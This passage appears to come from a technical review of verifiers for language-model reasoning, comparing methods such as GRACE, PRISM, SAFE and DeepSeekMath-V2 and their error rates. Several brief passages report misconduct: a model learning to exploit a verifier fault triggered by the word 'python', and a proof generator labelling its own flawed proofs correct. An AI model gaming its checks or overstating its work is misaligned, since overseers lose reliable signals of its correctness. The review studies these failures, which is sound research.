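Li and colleagues trained the supervisor at seven temperatures and ran the whole loop with each version. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, with initial demonstrations chosen by an encoder trained on the labelled sentences. The table gives micro-F1 for each benchmark, averaged over the 5-shot and 10-shot settings, followed by the average of all six scores. The paper divides the sum of the six scores by seven, so its printed averages are lower and would make every version appear worse than no correction.

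| Temperature | SemEval | TACRED | Re-TACRED | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.8 | 26.2 | 44.1 | 44.05 |
| 0.01 | 59.1 | 26.4 | 40.1 | 41.87 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 23.3 | 35.18 |
| 0.1 | 63.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 | 46.77 |
| 0.2 | 64.6 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 47.47 |
| 0.5 | 65.6 | 30.8 | 48.8 | 48.40 |
| 0.8 | 65.3 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 48.38 |
| 1 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 48.6 | 48.39 |

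At the two lowest temperatures, the loop scores below the uncorrected model, so using a badly trained verifier is worse than using none. The worst case is 10-shot Re-TACRED at temperature 0.05, where correction lowered micro-F1 from 45.53 to 22.07. When the verifier rejects a sound answer, the model tries again with demonstrations selected for a mistake it did not make, instead of those selected for the sentence.

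The worked example suggests one reason why low temperatures fail. With the same four similarities and a temperature of 0.05, the loss is only about 0.002 above its floor, so training has almost nothing left to correct, even though one negative pair (0.5) is nearly as similar as one of the positive pairs (0.6). This happens because the closest positive pair dominates the fraction. The paper doesn't specify whether the supervisor's vectors are scaled to length one. If they aren't, the similarities could be much larger than 1, and the same effect would occur at higher temperatures.

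Li and colleagues conclude from the best score, at a temperature of 0.5, that a moderate focus on difficult pairs can help. The evidence for this is weak, because the averages at 0.5, 0.8 and 1 differ by at most 0.02 points. The results do show that too strong a focus hurts performance and that the method is fairly stable above 0.1. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.2, which scored almost a point below the best average here, so the headline results do not depend on picking the most favourable temperature.

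### Contrasting steps that share a beginning

For multi-step reasoning, other researchers build pairs from different continuations of the same partial solution. In the problem about broken eggs, 36 − 4 and 36 − 12 both continue the step 3 × 12 = 36, but only the first is correct. Since the question and the earlier steps are identical, a verifier can't separate the two by topic or difficulty.

Khalifa and colleagues train the verifier in GRACE this way. It is an encoder of about 340 million parameters that gives each step a score instead of comparing it with stored examples. If δ is the right step's score minus the wrong step's, the loss for the pair is

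L = max(0, ζ − δ)

where ζ is a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the right step leads by the full margin, after which the pair has no further influence on training.

They also trained GRACE's verifier with two other losses and used its scores to choose each next step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy was 38.2% with the margin loss and 37.6% with a ranking loss, which keeps rewarding a wider gap but by less and less. Training on each step separately, with "correct" or "incorrect" as the target, gave 16.8%, so using pairs mattered much more than which paired loss was used. SRVF gained far less from its pairs, perhaps because its verifier does a different job. GRACE's verifier ranks candidate steps for the same problem, and its training pairs match that task. SRVF's rationale supervisor compares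 a rationale with stored ones about other sentences, which its pairs cover only in part.

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that process reward models, which are verifiers that score each step of a solution, accept too many wrong steps. They use pairs to fix this. They blame the fault partly on the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of labelled solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A verifier trained on one step at a time can do well on such data by favouring the label "correct".

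Their method, PRISM, uses the same ranking loss that Khalifa and colleagues tested, −log σ(δ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. PRM800K's labels yielded about 26,000 pairs of steps that follow the same beginning. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from a solution as wrong continuations of an earlier point in it. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, stating the final root before simplifying is a wrong next step even if the root is correct. This increased the data to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

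They tested the result on PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in reasoning steps. The percentages are the share of wrong steps that each verifier accepted and the share of correct steps that it rejected.

| Verifier | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 69.34% | 4.27% |
| Trained further on 12,000 pairs | 61.13% | 7.10% |
| Trained further on the enlarged data, one step at a time | 67.00% | 6.00% |
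| PRISM | 47.13% | 12.69% |

The enlarged data made little difference without the paired loss. Using the two together cut missed errors by about a third but roughly tripled false alarms. A stricter cut-off on the original verifier would also have caught more errors and raised more false alarms, though Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM had the better trade-off across cut-offs. Some of the new false alarms may come from how they built the extra pairs, since a verifier that learns to penalise steps for coming too early could also reject a solution that legitimately skips some working.

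PRISM also limits how difficult the pairs can be. Before training, Agrawal and colleagues discard every pair in which the verifier scores the wrong step above the right one, and they introduce the rest in order from easy to hard. They report that training with paired losses works poorly when the comparisons are too hard, which is consistent with the damage that low temperatures did to the rationale supervisor.

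A pair can also consist of whole solutions. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a model to write the reasoning when given both a problem and its answer, much as label-guided intervention asks for a rationale when the label is known. When trained only to reproduce correct reasoning, the model tended to ignore the given answer and sometimes reasoned to a different one. The researchers suspect this happened because the answer is so much shorter than the reasoning. They added a margin loss like GRACE's, which trains the model to assign a higher average log-probability to solutions that reach the correct answer than to solutions of the same problem that do not. The model's tendency to ignore the answer is a reason for the derivation check in label-guided intervention, although Li and colleagues prompt an existing model instead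 of training one.

### Contrast without paired training

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares good and bad reasoning without any training, though its verdict resembles the bias score. While a language model reasons, it computes internal vectors called hidden states. CLUE subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end to summarize how the reasoning changed them. Liang and colleagues averaged these summaries over 10,000 correct solutions and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones. CLUE accepts a new solution if its summary is closer to the average for correct solutions.

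On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, this simple rule correctly classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions as right or wrong. GPT-4o, which saw only the part of each solution after the reasoning, correctly classified 58.6%. With a stronger four-billion-parameter model, the rule scored 81.1% and GPT-4o scored 80.1%. About 79% of that model's solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have scored nearly as well. CLUE also accepted almost half of the model's wrong solutions.

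Liang and colleagues also tested CLUE on questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities. On the smaller model's solutions, CLUE scored 60.4% and GPT-4o scored 54.0%. The researchers treat this as strong evidence that hidden states encode correctness outside mathematics too. But the two classes had 1,263 and 2,737 solutions, so always choosing the larger class would have scored 68.4%. The evidence for these subjects is much weaker than the evidence for mathematics.

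CLUE uses a single average for all incorrect solutions, so, like a right-or-wrong classifier, it cannot identify which mistake a model made. It also needs the model's hidden states, which companies generally do not provide for their commercial models. The rationale supervisor needs only text, so Li and colleagues could use it with GPT-3.5.

Both methods depend on labelled examples. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) describes LOVER, a verifier that does not need them. For each solution, it creates two texts, one ending "This is a true answer" and the other "This is a false answer". A small network then turns the language model's internal features for each text into a probability that the statement is valid. Because LOVER contrasts two claims about the same reasoning, the researchers do not have to find or produce bad reasoning.

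*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) contrasts answers. A step scores highly if reading it makes the language model more likely to give the correct answer and less likely to give any of several wrong ones. The researchers average the score over several prompt wordings and use it as training data for a verifier. This takes less computation than the usual method, which completes each partial solution many times and counts how often it ends correctly. The score would be easy to compute in relation extraction, where the benchmark already supplies the wrong answers. For the eggs sentence, a rationale would score well if it raised the probability of Entity-Destination and lowered that of the nine other labels. The score could flag an "unbiased" rationale that leaves the probability of Content-Container almost as high as before. The derivation check passes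 such a rationale as long as the model still chooses the correct label.

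## Verifiers for reasoning that takes many steps

A rationale for a relation label usually contains a single inference, so a verifier can accept or reject it as a whole. A maths problem, or a question that draws on several documents, takes a chain of inferences, and an early mistake can make every later step wrong. The mistake can also go unnoticed if the final answer is correct. In the problem about three boxes of 12 eggs, where four eggs break, a solution might give each box 12 − 4 = 8 good eggs and conclude that 8 × 4 = 32 are left. This answer is correct only because two errors cancel out. The solution subtracts four broken eggs from every box and then counts four boxes instead of three.

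A longer chain also gives the verifier more chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 12.69% per step, PRISM would raise at least one false alarm in 74% of sound ten-step solutions if its errors were independent. The verifier that PRISM started from has a rate of 4.27%, which would still produce at least one false alarm in 35% of them.

### Outcome, process and generative verifiers

An outcome verifier learns from whole solutions, each labeled by whether its final answer is right. The egg solution above would be labeled correct. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) cites *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) as an example of this approach, in which a verifier scores several completed solutions and the system keeps the most promising. The labels take almost no effort to produce when an answer key exists.

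A process verifier learns from a label on each step. An annotator would mark "each box has 8 good eggs" as wrong, whatever the final answer. Annotators are expensive, so some researchers label steps with rollouts instead. They have a model continue from a step repeatedly and count how often it reaches the right answer. Most rollouts from the egg step would multiply 8 by three and get 24, which is wrong, so the step would score badly. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives PRM800K as its example of human step labels and Math-Shepherd as its example of rollouts. A third method, OmegaPRM, searches each solution for its first error.

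Rollouts measure whether a model can finish from a given step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is sound. A correct step towards a difficult method may score low because the model cannot carry the method through, and a wrong step may score well if later errors tend to cancel it. Human labels can be wrong too, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) put the share of faulty labels in PRM800K at about 20% in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Even so, Lightman and colleagues, who collected PRM800K, found that step labels trained better verifiers than outcome labels did.

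A generative verifier writes a critique before it gives a verdict. For the egg solution, it might write that the problem has four broken eggs in total while this step removes four from every box, and then conclude "incorrect". It can be trained to imitate critiques written by a person or a stronger model, or rewarded for reaching the same verdict as an expert. Unlike a bare score, the critique can go straight into the next prompt as feedback. But generative verifiers are also easier to manipulate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, simple text patterns fooled them in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that output only a score were robust to them.

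### Checking one fact at a time

Multi-hop questions cannot be answered from a single passage. To find the nationality of the director of the film *3000 Nights*, a model needs one passage that names the director, Mai Masri, and another that describes Masri as a Palestinian filmmaker. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) presents a verifier that checks such reasoning as the model produces it.

SAFE makes the generator write each step as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as (3000 Nights, directed by, Mai Masri). The verifier reads the question, the passages and the steps so far. It either accepts the new step or assigns it one of ten error types, with a diagnosis and guidance for fixing it. The generator then revises the rejected step, with at most three retries. SAFE's training examples put the error type before the diagnosis, so the diagnosis seems to explain a verdict already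 reached. A generative verifier would write its critique first and use it to reach the verdict.

The ten types fall into four categories. The examples here are invented.

| Category | Error types | Example for the *3000 Nights* question |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Overthinking, inefficiency, off-topic step, redundancy | Stating a second time that Masri directed the film |
| Attribution | Unsupported claim, premature attribution, missed information, contradiction | Going from the film straight to "Palestinian" without naming the director |
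| Logical | Logical fallacy | Inferring the director's nationality from the film's setting |
| Final answer | Wrong conclusion | Answering "Mai Masri" when the question asks for a nationality |

Kwon and colleagues trained the verifier, a version of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using errors of each type that a larger model inserted into sound chains. Inserted errors may not prepare a model for real ones, as Wu and colleagues found with self-correction. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained a first version, looked for mistakes it kept making, such as confusing entities with similar names, and added 848 hard cases of those kinds. These cases raised the whole system's final accuracy by 2.9 points on average.

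The evaluation of SAFE used five generators and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. In one baseline, the generator wrote the same kind of steps without a verifier, and in the other, it checked its own steps.

| Generator | No verification | Self-verification | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
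| Qwen 3 8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 8.8 points compares SAFE with the average without verification. Against the better baseline for each generator, SAFE's gains range from 4.9 to 11.1 points and average 7.3. Two stronger generators, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained 3.0 and 3.3 points, but on only 300 questions, so each gain is nine or ten more correct answers.

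The generators start up to 14 points apart and all finish within two points of one another. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains come from external verification and not from any particular generator. It may also mean that the verifier does part of the generator's work. For Llama 3.1 8B, guidance alone gave 85.4%, the same as guidance with a diagnosis, while a diagnosis alone gave 77.9%. A verifier that has read the passages and explains how to fix a step is doing almost the same task as answering the question. Testing the fine-tuned verifier alone on the questions would help to separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include that baseline.

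The test questions also suit the method. Before testing, Kwon and colleagues removed every question for which their software could not find a path of supported triples, between 3% and 14% of each validation set. Many of these removals were justified. For example, the benchmark's answer to the question about *3000 Nights* is "Lebanon", which contradicts the benchmark's own passage. But the filter also removed some sound questions, so accuracy on the full benchmarks could differ.

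### Checking equations as the model writes them

Elimelech and colleagues also check reasoning during generation, but they use an algebra program instead of a trained verifier. Simple pattern-matching picks out each equation as the model completes it. The program then evaluates both sides, substituting sample numbers for any variables, and compares the results. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on a CPU, while the model continues writing on the GPU.

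If the two sides differ, the system stops the model and deletes whatever it wrote after the faulty line. It keeps the line itself and appends a short remark, written as if the model were reconsidering, that gives both values and proposes redoing the step. The model then continues. The system intervenes at most three times per question and never supplies the correct line.

The test used 2,700 problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each.

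| Generator | Correct, plain generation | Correct, with checking | Answers with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The answers grew only 6–7% longer. To see where the gains came from, Elimelech and colleagues ran the same checks on the plain model's finished answers, without intervening. Among answers that failed a check, accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher when the system intervened, while accuracy among the rest hardly changed. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems that the plain model solved in some attempts but not others, which suggests that the checks mostly recover solutions the model could already produce.

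More than half of Qwen3-30B's plain answers contained a line that failed the check, but only 37.6% of all its plain answers were wrong. At least 15% therefore contained a failed line and still ended correctly. In some of these, the model may have corrected an error later in the answer. In others, the check may have flagged a correct line. The program is meant to skip equations that state a condition to solve, partly by ignoring those whose two sides contain different variables. An equation such as x² = 2x + 3 has the same variable on both sides, so it would presumably be checked and fail, though nothing is wrong with it.

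Another weakness of the method is that it tests each equation without reference to the problem. It would pass the nonsensical egg solution because 12 − 4 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32 are both true. No improvement to the filter would fix this.

### Proofs without an answer key

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so its verifier has to judge the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative verifier to do this. It lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs on the same scale. If the verifier's output followed the required format, its reward during training was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's.

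Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 receives the full reward even if the flaws it lists do not exist. Its score would be accurate but its feedback useless, because the generator would try to fix imaginary errors. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

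They then trained the proof generator to write a proof followed by a critique and score of its own work. Leaving aside the format requirement, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-critique)

A generator gets no reward for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, but gets 0.24 if it labels the proof a failure and correctly explains why. This matters because an earlier version, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to label its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

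For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each. In every round it takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight critiques, preferably ones that report a flaw, and writes a revised proof from each pair. It stops after 16 rounds, or when a proof passes all 64 checks. Human experts judged that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

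These contest scores have no matching run without the loop, so they don't show how much the feedback contributed. Shao and colleagues come closer to measuring this in a smaller experiment on 31 shortlisted Olympiad problems. Average proof quality, as graded by their own verifier, improved substantially as they raised the limit from one attempt to eight.

Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is strict. If each check misses a particular flaw 90% of the time, and the checks are independent, the flaw survives all 64 about once in 850 cases. But if each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 1% of the time, only 53% of sound proofs would pass. The checks are also unlikely to be independent, since they all come from one model and a flaw it cannot recognise will pass every time. Using different models may not help much, because in another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, nine leading models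 acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### When a verifier changes what it has to judge

Computer scientists call accepting a bad step a soundness error and rejecting a good step a completeness error. These are the missed errors and false alarms of earlier sections, applied to single steps. Many machine-learning papers call a missed error a "false positive", because the verifier wrongly gave a positive verdict.

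A verifier inside a loop affects its own future inputs. The generator responds to each rejection, so the steps it proposes next may differ from anything in the verifier's training data. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Verify to Amplify*. Their verifier learns from a series of solutions that can arrive in any order and from any source. For each one, it names the first faulty step or declares that there is none, and an expert then gives the correct verdict. The verifier makes a soundness error if it names a step after the first faulty one, and a completeness error if it names a step too early.

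Their analysis shows that a learner can make many more mistakes if it must never accept a bad solution. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules for judging solutions, and the learner has to find the correct one. If it follows the majority of the rules that still fit the evidence, it makes at most ten mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. A learner that must never accept a bad solution may make up to 1,023. This happens when each rule rejects exactly one solution, a different one for each rule, so the learner may have to reject nearly every solution once before it knows which rule is correct. If it is allowed a single soundness error (accepting a bad solution), it can accept everything until the expert corrects it, and that correction identifies the rule.

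They also show what a good verifier can do for a weak generator. Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of producing a correct next step. It will complete a ten-step solution correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, it will succeed about 99% of the time. For a learned verifier, Balcan and colleagues prove that the combined system gives either a solution or "I don't know", with these limits:

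P(wrong solution) ≤ ε_s

P("I don't know") ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

Here γ is the share of problems on which the generator is good enough, and δ is a small failure probability that the designer chooses. The terms ε_s and ε_c depend on how many soundness and completeness errors the learning method can make. The system can output a wrong solution only if the verifier makes a soundness error, so Balcan and colleagues recommend limiting soundness errors more strictly than completeness errors.

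The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The set of candidate verifiers must contain one that agrees perfectly with the expert. The correctness of each step must depend only on the problem and the steps before it. After every correct partial solution it produces, the generator must have at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a correct next step, which rules out valid steps that lead to a dead end. An expert must also be available to label steps during training, unless there is a complete list of correct solutions for each training problem. No one has shown that the assumption of a perfect verifier holds for neural networks trained on data like PRM800K, which contains faulty labels.

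Balcan and colleagues also prove that a verifier's error rates depend on where its training transcripts come from. They construct a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, then starts proposing a bad step that it almost never produces otherwise. Transcripts of the generator working with a perfect verifier contain no such episodes, so a verifier trained only on them never learns to reject the bad step. If this verifier is trained on m transcripts and chosen from a class of complexity d, it makes either completeness errors at a constant rate, regardless of m, or soundness errors at a rate of at least order d/m. Training on the results of the verifier's own decisions reduces the soundness error rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

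That generator is a worst case built for the proof, but real systems also differ in whether they expose the verifier to the current generator's mistakes. SAFE does so with extra hard cases, and DeepSeekMath-V2 does so by repeatedly retraining the verifier on new proofs. SRVF trains its rationale supervisor once, on rationales collected before the loop runs. On a second attempt, the model is prompted with demonstrations chosen for a suspected mistake, and prompts of this kind were not used to produce the supervisor's training data.

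### How often verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of right answers that it rejects. The table gives three measurements from their survey, all for whole responses rather than single steps.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
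| Rule-based checker, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scorer, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The two rows for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which defines the two errors in the same way. In its typical examples, a rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3, and a language model may approve a wrong solution because of superficial cues. Model judges often lean towards accepting solutions, but the last row shows that a trained verifier can lean heavily towards rejecting them.

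The judge accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the generator is right. If the generator gets 80% of its answers right, 9% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If it gets only 20% right, that share would rise to 62%, even though the judge is just as reliable.

This ambiguity affects the most alarming recent figures. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) reports false-positive rates of 76% to 98% for nine ways of checking answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on 300 problems of six kinds. It defines the rate as the fraction of problems where the check marked a wrong answer correct. This can hardly be a fraction of all 300 problems, because the setup with the 98% rate had an average score of about 18%. If the rate is a share of the wrong answers, as in Gupta and Joshi's definition, the checks caught few of them. If it is a share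 of the accepted answers, a check that accepted everything would score about 80%, because only about a fifth of the models' answers were right. One of the nine checks had access to the correct answers and still shows 87%, which is hard to explain under either definition. Because the definition is unclear, these rates should not be compared with the 33.6%.

A pilot experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Huang had both models pause every three steps to review their own reasoning. Of 100 reviews Huang audited, 90 were formulaic and flagged no problem. Across 120 runs, reviewing changed the answer once.

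Huang's remedy, ReFlect, moves the checking into ordinary code. A program sorts each problem by its form and sends it to a suitable tool, such as one that runs algebra in Python. Some tools make the model try again if its output has the wrong format. Average scores across five kinds of task rose by 7 to 29 points for all six models tested. Much of this gain came from household planning, where scores rose from below 5% to between 34% and 49%. For that task, ReFlect uses a purpose-built program that tracks what each action changes. The results are therefore stronger evidence for good tools than for sending verdicts back to a model.

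### What error rate a loop can tolerate

In a loop that only retries, missed errors are usually more dangerous than false alarms, because a false alarm leads to another attempt while a missed error ends the loop with a wrong answer. Suppose the generator cannot solve a problem and the loop allows five attempts, as SRVF's does. A judge that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers would end up accepting one 87% of the time. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a judge that accepts only about 1% of wrong answers. These numbers assume that the verdicts are independent. A generator that repeats the same wrong answer will tend to get the same verdict, so the real risk is probably lower, but 33.6% still looks far too high for problems the generator cannot solve.

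False alarms do little harm only if the next attempt is about as good as the last. With three retries per step, as in SAFE, a verifier that rejected sound steps 10% of the time would reject four in a row once in 10,000 cases. But when the verifier rejects a correct step, the generator may replace it with a worse one, as in Balcan and colleagues' constructed example. The effect on accuracy depends on how the generator responds to rejection as well as on the two error rates.

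More direct measurements exist for loops that use the verdicts to train the generator. A common summary of a verifier's quality there is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

The MATH-500 judge has a J of 0.50, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that ignores the answer. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, derives that random errors slow learning if J is above zero and make the model worse if J is below zero. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when the verdicts on 40% of questions were reversed, which gives a J of 0.2. It reached 75.85% with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that using much more computation did not eliminate the loss of accuracy caused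 by a poor verifier in two small models.

Verifier errors that the generator can learn to trigger are far more harmful than random ones. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers made a verifier wrongly accept answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier had no such fault. A loop that only retries can't learn to exploit a fault like this, but it still stops at the first answer the verifier accepts, even if that answer is wrong.

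A verifier whose error rate is tolerable with one generator may make too many errors with another. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected far more correct answers on harder problems, with a rate of 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest.

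## What a verdict on the rationale says about the answer

Even a verifier that never misjudged a rationale would misjudge some answers, because a correct answer can come with a flawed rationale, and a plausible rationale can leave out the reason the model chose a wrong answer.

Three claims are distinct: the answer is right, the rationale supports the answer, and the rationale is faithful. A rationale supports an answer if anyone who accepted its statements would have good reason to give the same answer. It is faithful if it names what actually led the model to its answer. The invented cases below show how some of these claims can be true while others are false for the sentence "please move the eggs into the box", whose correct label is Entity-Destination.

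| Answer right | Rationale supports it | Rationale faithful | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The model copies Entity-Destination from the last demonstration, then explains that "move" makes the box a destination |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model chooses Entity-Destination because "eggs" comes before "box", and gives that as its reason |
| Yes | No | No | The model copies Entity-Destination from the last demonstration, then explains that the box holds the eggs |
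| No | Yes | Yes | The model chooses Content-Container because it associates boxes with storage, and explains that boxes store things such as eggs |
| No | Yes | No | The model copies Content-Container from the last demonstration, then explains that boxes store things such as eggs |
| No | No | Yes | The model chooses Content-Container because "eggs" comes before "box", and gives that as its reason |

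A verifier can tell from reading a rationale whether it supports the answer, but not whether it is faithful, because different causes can produce the same text, as with relation bias. Distinguishing those causes requires an experiment, such as changing the last demonstration to see whether the label also changes.

### Changing only the rationale

Many question-answering systems use one model call to write an answer with a rationale and another to verify them. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, measured how the rationale affects the second call. They used 400 multi-hop questions, 200 from MuSiQue and 100 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. For each question, they fixed the evidence passages and candidate answer and varied only the rationale. The verifier, a DeepSeek model, returned its own final answer and a yes-or-no verdict on support.

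The verifier judged the candidate answer to each question under five conditions: with no rationale, with the original rationale, with a harmless paraphrase of it, and with two corrupted versions. The entity swap replaced a key name, date, place or relation with an incompatible one. The answer conflict made the rationale imply a different answer from the candidate. The table compares the paraphrase and the two corrupted versions with the original rationale and gives the range across the benchmarks. One prompt told the verifier to check the rationale, and a neutral prompt asked only whether the evidence supported the answer.

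| Change to the rationale | Support verdict changed, checking prompt | Support verdict changed, neutral prompt | Final answer changed, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1–4% | 0–2.5% | 0–1% |
| Entity swap | 34–55% | 10–17.5% | 2–15% |
| Answer conflict | 35–51% | 14–22% | 9–30% |

The verifier responded to content rather than wording. Repeating the original condition changed 1.5% of the verdicts, so paraphrasing had little or no effect of its own. Corrupted rationales changed the support verdict far more often than the final answer, and the final answer stayed the same in at least 64.7% of the cases where the verdict changed.

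Compared with no rationale, original rationales changed the share of correct final answers by at most one percentage point on each benchmark. This is partly because the verifier already had a candidate answer to repeat. When Zhang and Wu withheld the candidate on HotpotQA, accuracy was 64% without a rationale and 68% with the original one, a difference of four questions. Corrupting the rationale still changed support verdicts more often than answers in that test, with entity swaps changing 60% of verdicts and 13% of answers.

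Individual verdicts also changed more than the overall rates suggest. On MuSiQue, the verifier judged 86.5% of answers supported when given no rationale and 85.5% when given the original one, but its verdict differed on 14% of the questions. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

The verifier's acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. With the original rationales, it accepted 85.5% of the MuSiQue answers, although only 52% matched the answer key. Part of the gap comes from right answers that were marked wrong because they were worded differently from the key. An audit of 34 MuSiQue outputs with their original rationales found 4 such answers. Zhang and Wu call the original rationales "faithful", but they did not test what had led the model to its answers, and 11 of the 100 rationales they audited across the benchmarks misstated the evidence.

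Human auditors also examined 48 corrupted rationales and found that 42 were valid corruptions. In 13 of those 42 cases, the verifier rejected an output whose answer was still correct. One of these corruptions changed the city where Fiorello La Guardia was mayor from New York to Chicago. In another 16 cases, the verifier still accepted the output, including one where the corruption changed the location of a record company's headquarters from Santa Monica to New York.

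These rates depend heavily on the verifier. On HotpotQA, corruption changed 75–77% of verdicts from a Qwen model, 28% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2–8% from a DeepSeek reasoning model. Zhang and Wu suggest that the reasoning model may use the evidence to work out whether the answer is supported, and ignore the rationale. A bad rationale would then not affect its judgement of the answer, but the model would also be a poor judge of the rationale.

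### When only the rationale fails

A single verdict doesn't show whether the answer or the rationale is at fault. Zhang and Wu tested this on HotpotQA by asking the verifier to judge separately whether the evidence supported the answer, whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence, and whether the output as a whole was acceptable.

| Rationale shown | Answer accepted | Rationale accepted | Whole output accepted |
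|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Entity swap | 90% | 12% | 12% |
| Answer conflict | 84% | 11% | 9% |

The overall verdict followed the verdict on the rationale. The prompt may have encouraged the verifier to separate the answer from the rationale by asking it to, but the earlier single verdicts show some of the same pattern. After entity swaps, the single-verdict verifier rejected 24 outputs whose answers were correct. The new version accepted the answer in 16 of them.

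In the entity-swap condition, the verifier rejected 88 of the 100 outputs but accepted 90 of the answers as supported, so it rejected at least 78 outputs whose answers it accepted. A loop that generated a new answer after each rejection could replace any of those answers with a wrong one. A safer loop would keep the accepted answer and repair the rationale, and would retry the question only when the verifier rejects the answer.

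SRVF can't keep a label while rejecting its rationale, because a rejection replaces both. Separate verdicts would let it keep a correct Entity-Destination label even when the rationale misdescribed the eggs. The two verdicts would not be fully independent, though. Acceptance of the answers fell from 100% to 84% when the rationale implied a different answer, with the evidence unchanged. Judging the answer in a separate call that omits the rationale would prevent this.

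The gap between answers and support may also be smaller in relation extraction. On SciFact, a benchmark where the answer is whether evidence supports a scientific claim, corrupted rationales changed the final label in 34–45% of cases. Like SciFact, relation extraction has a short list of possible answers, and a rationale that assigns the role "Container" to the box points directly to one of them.

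### More checks can make the verdict worse

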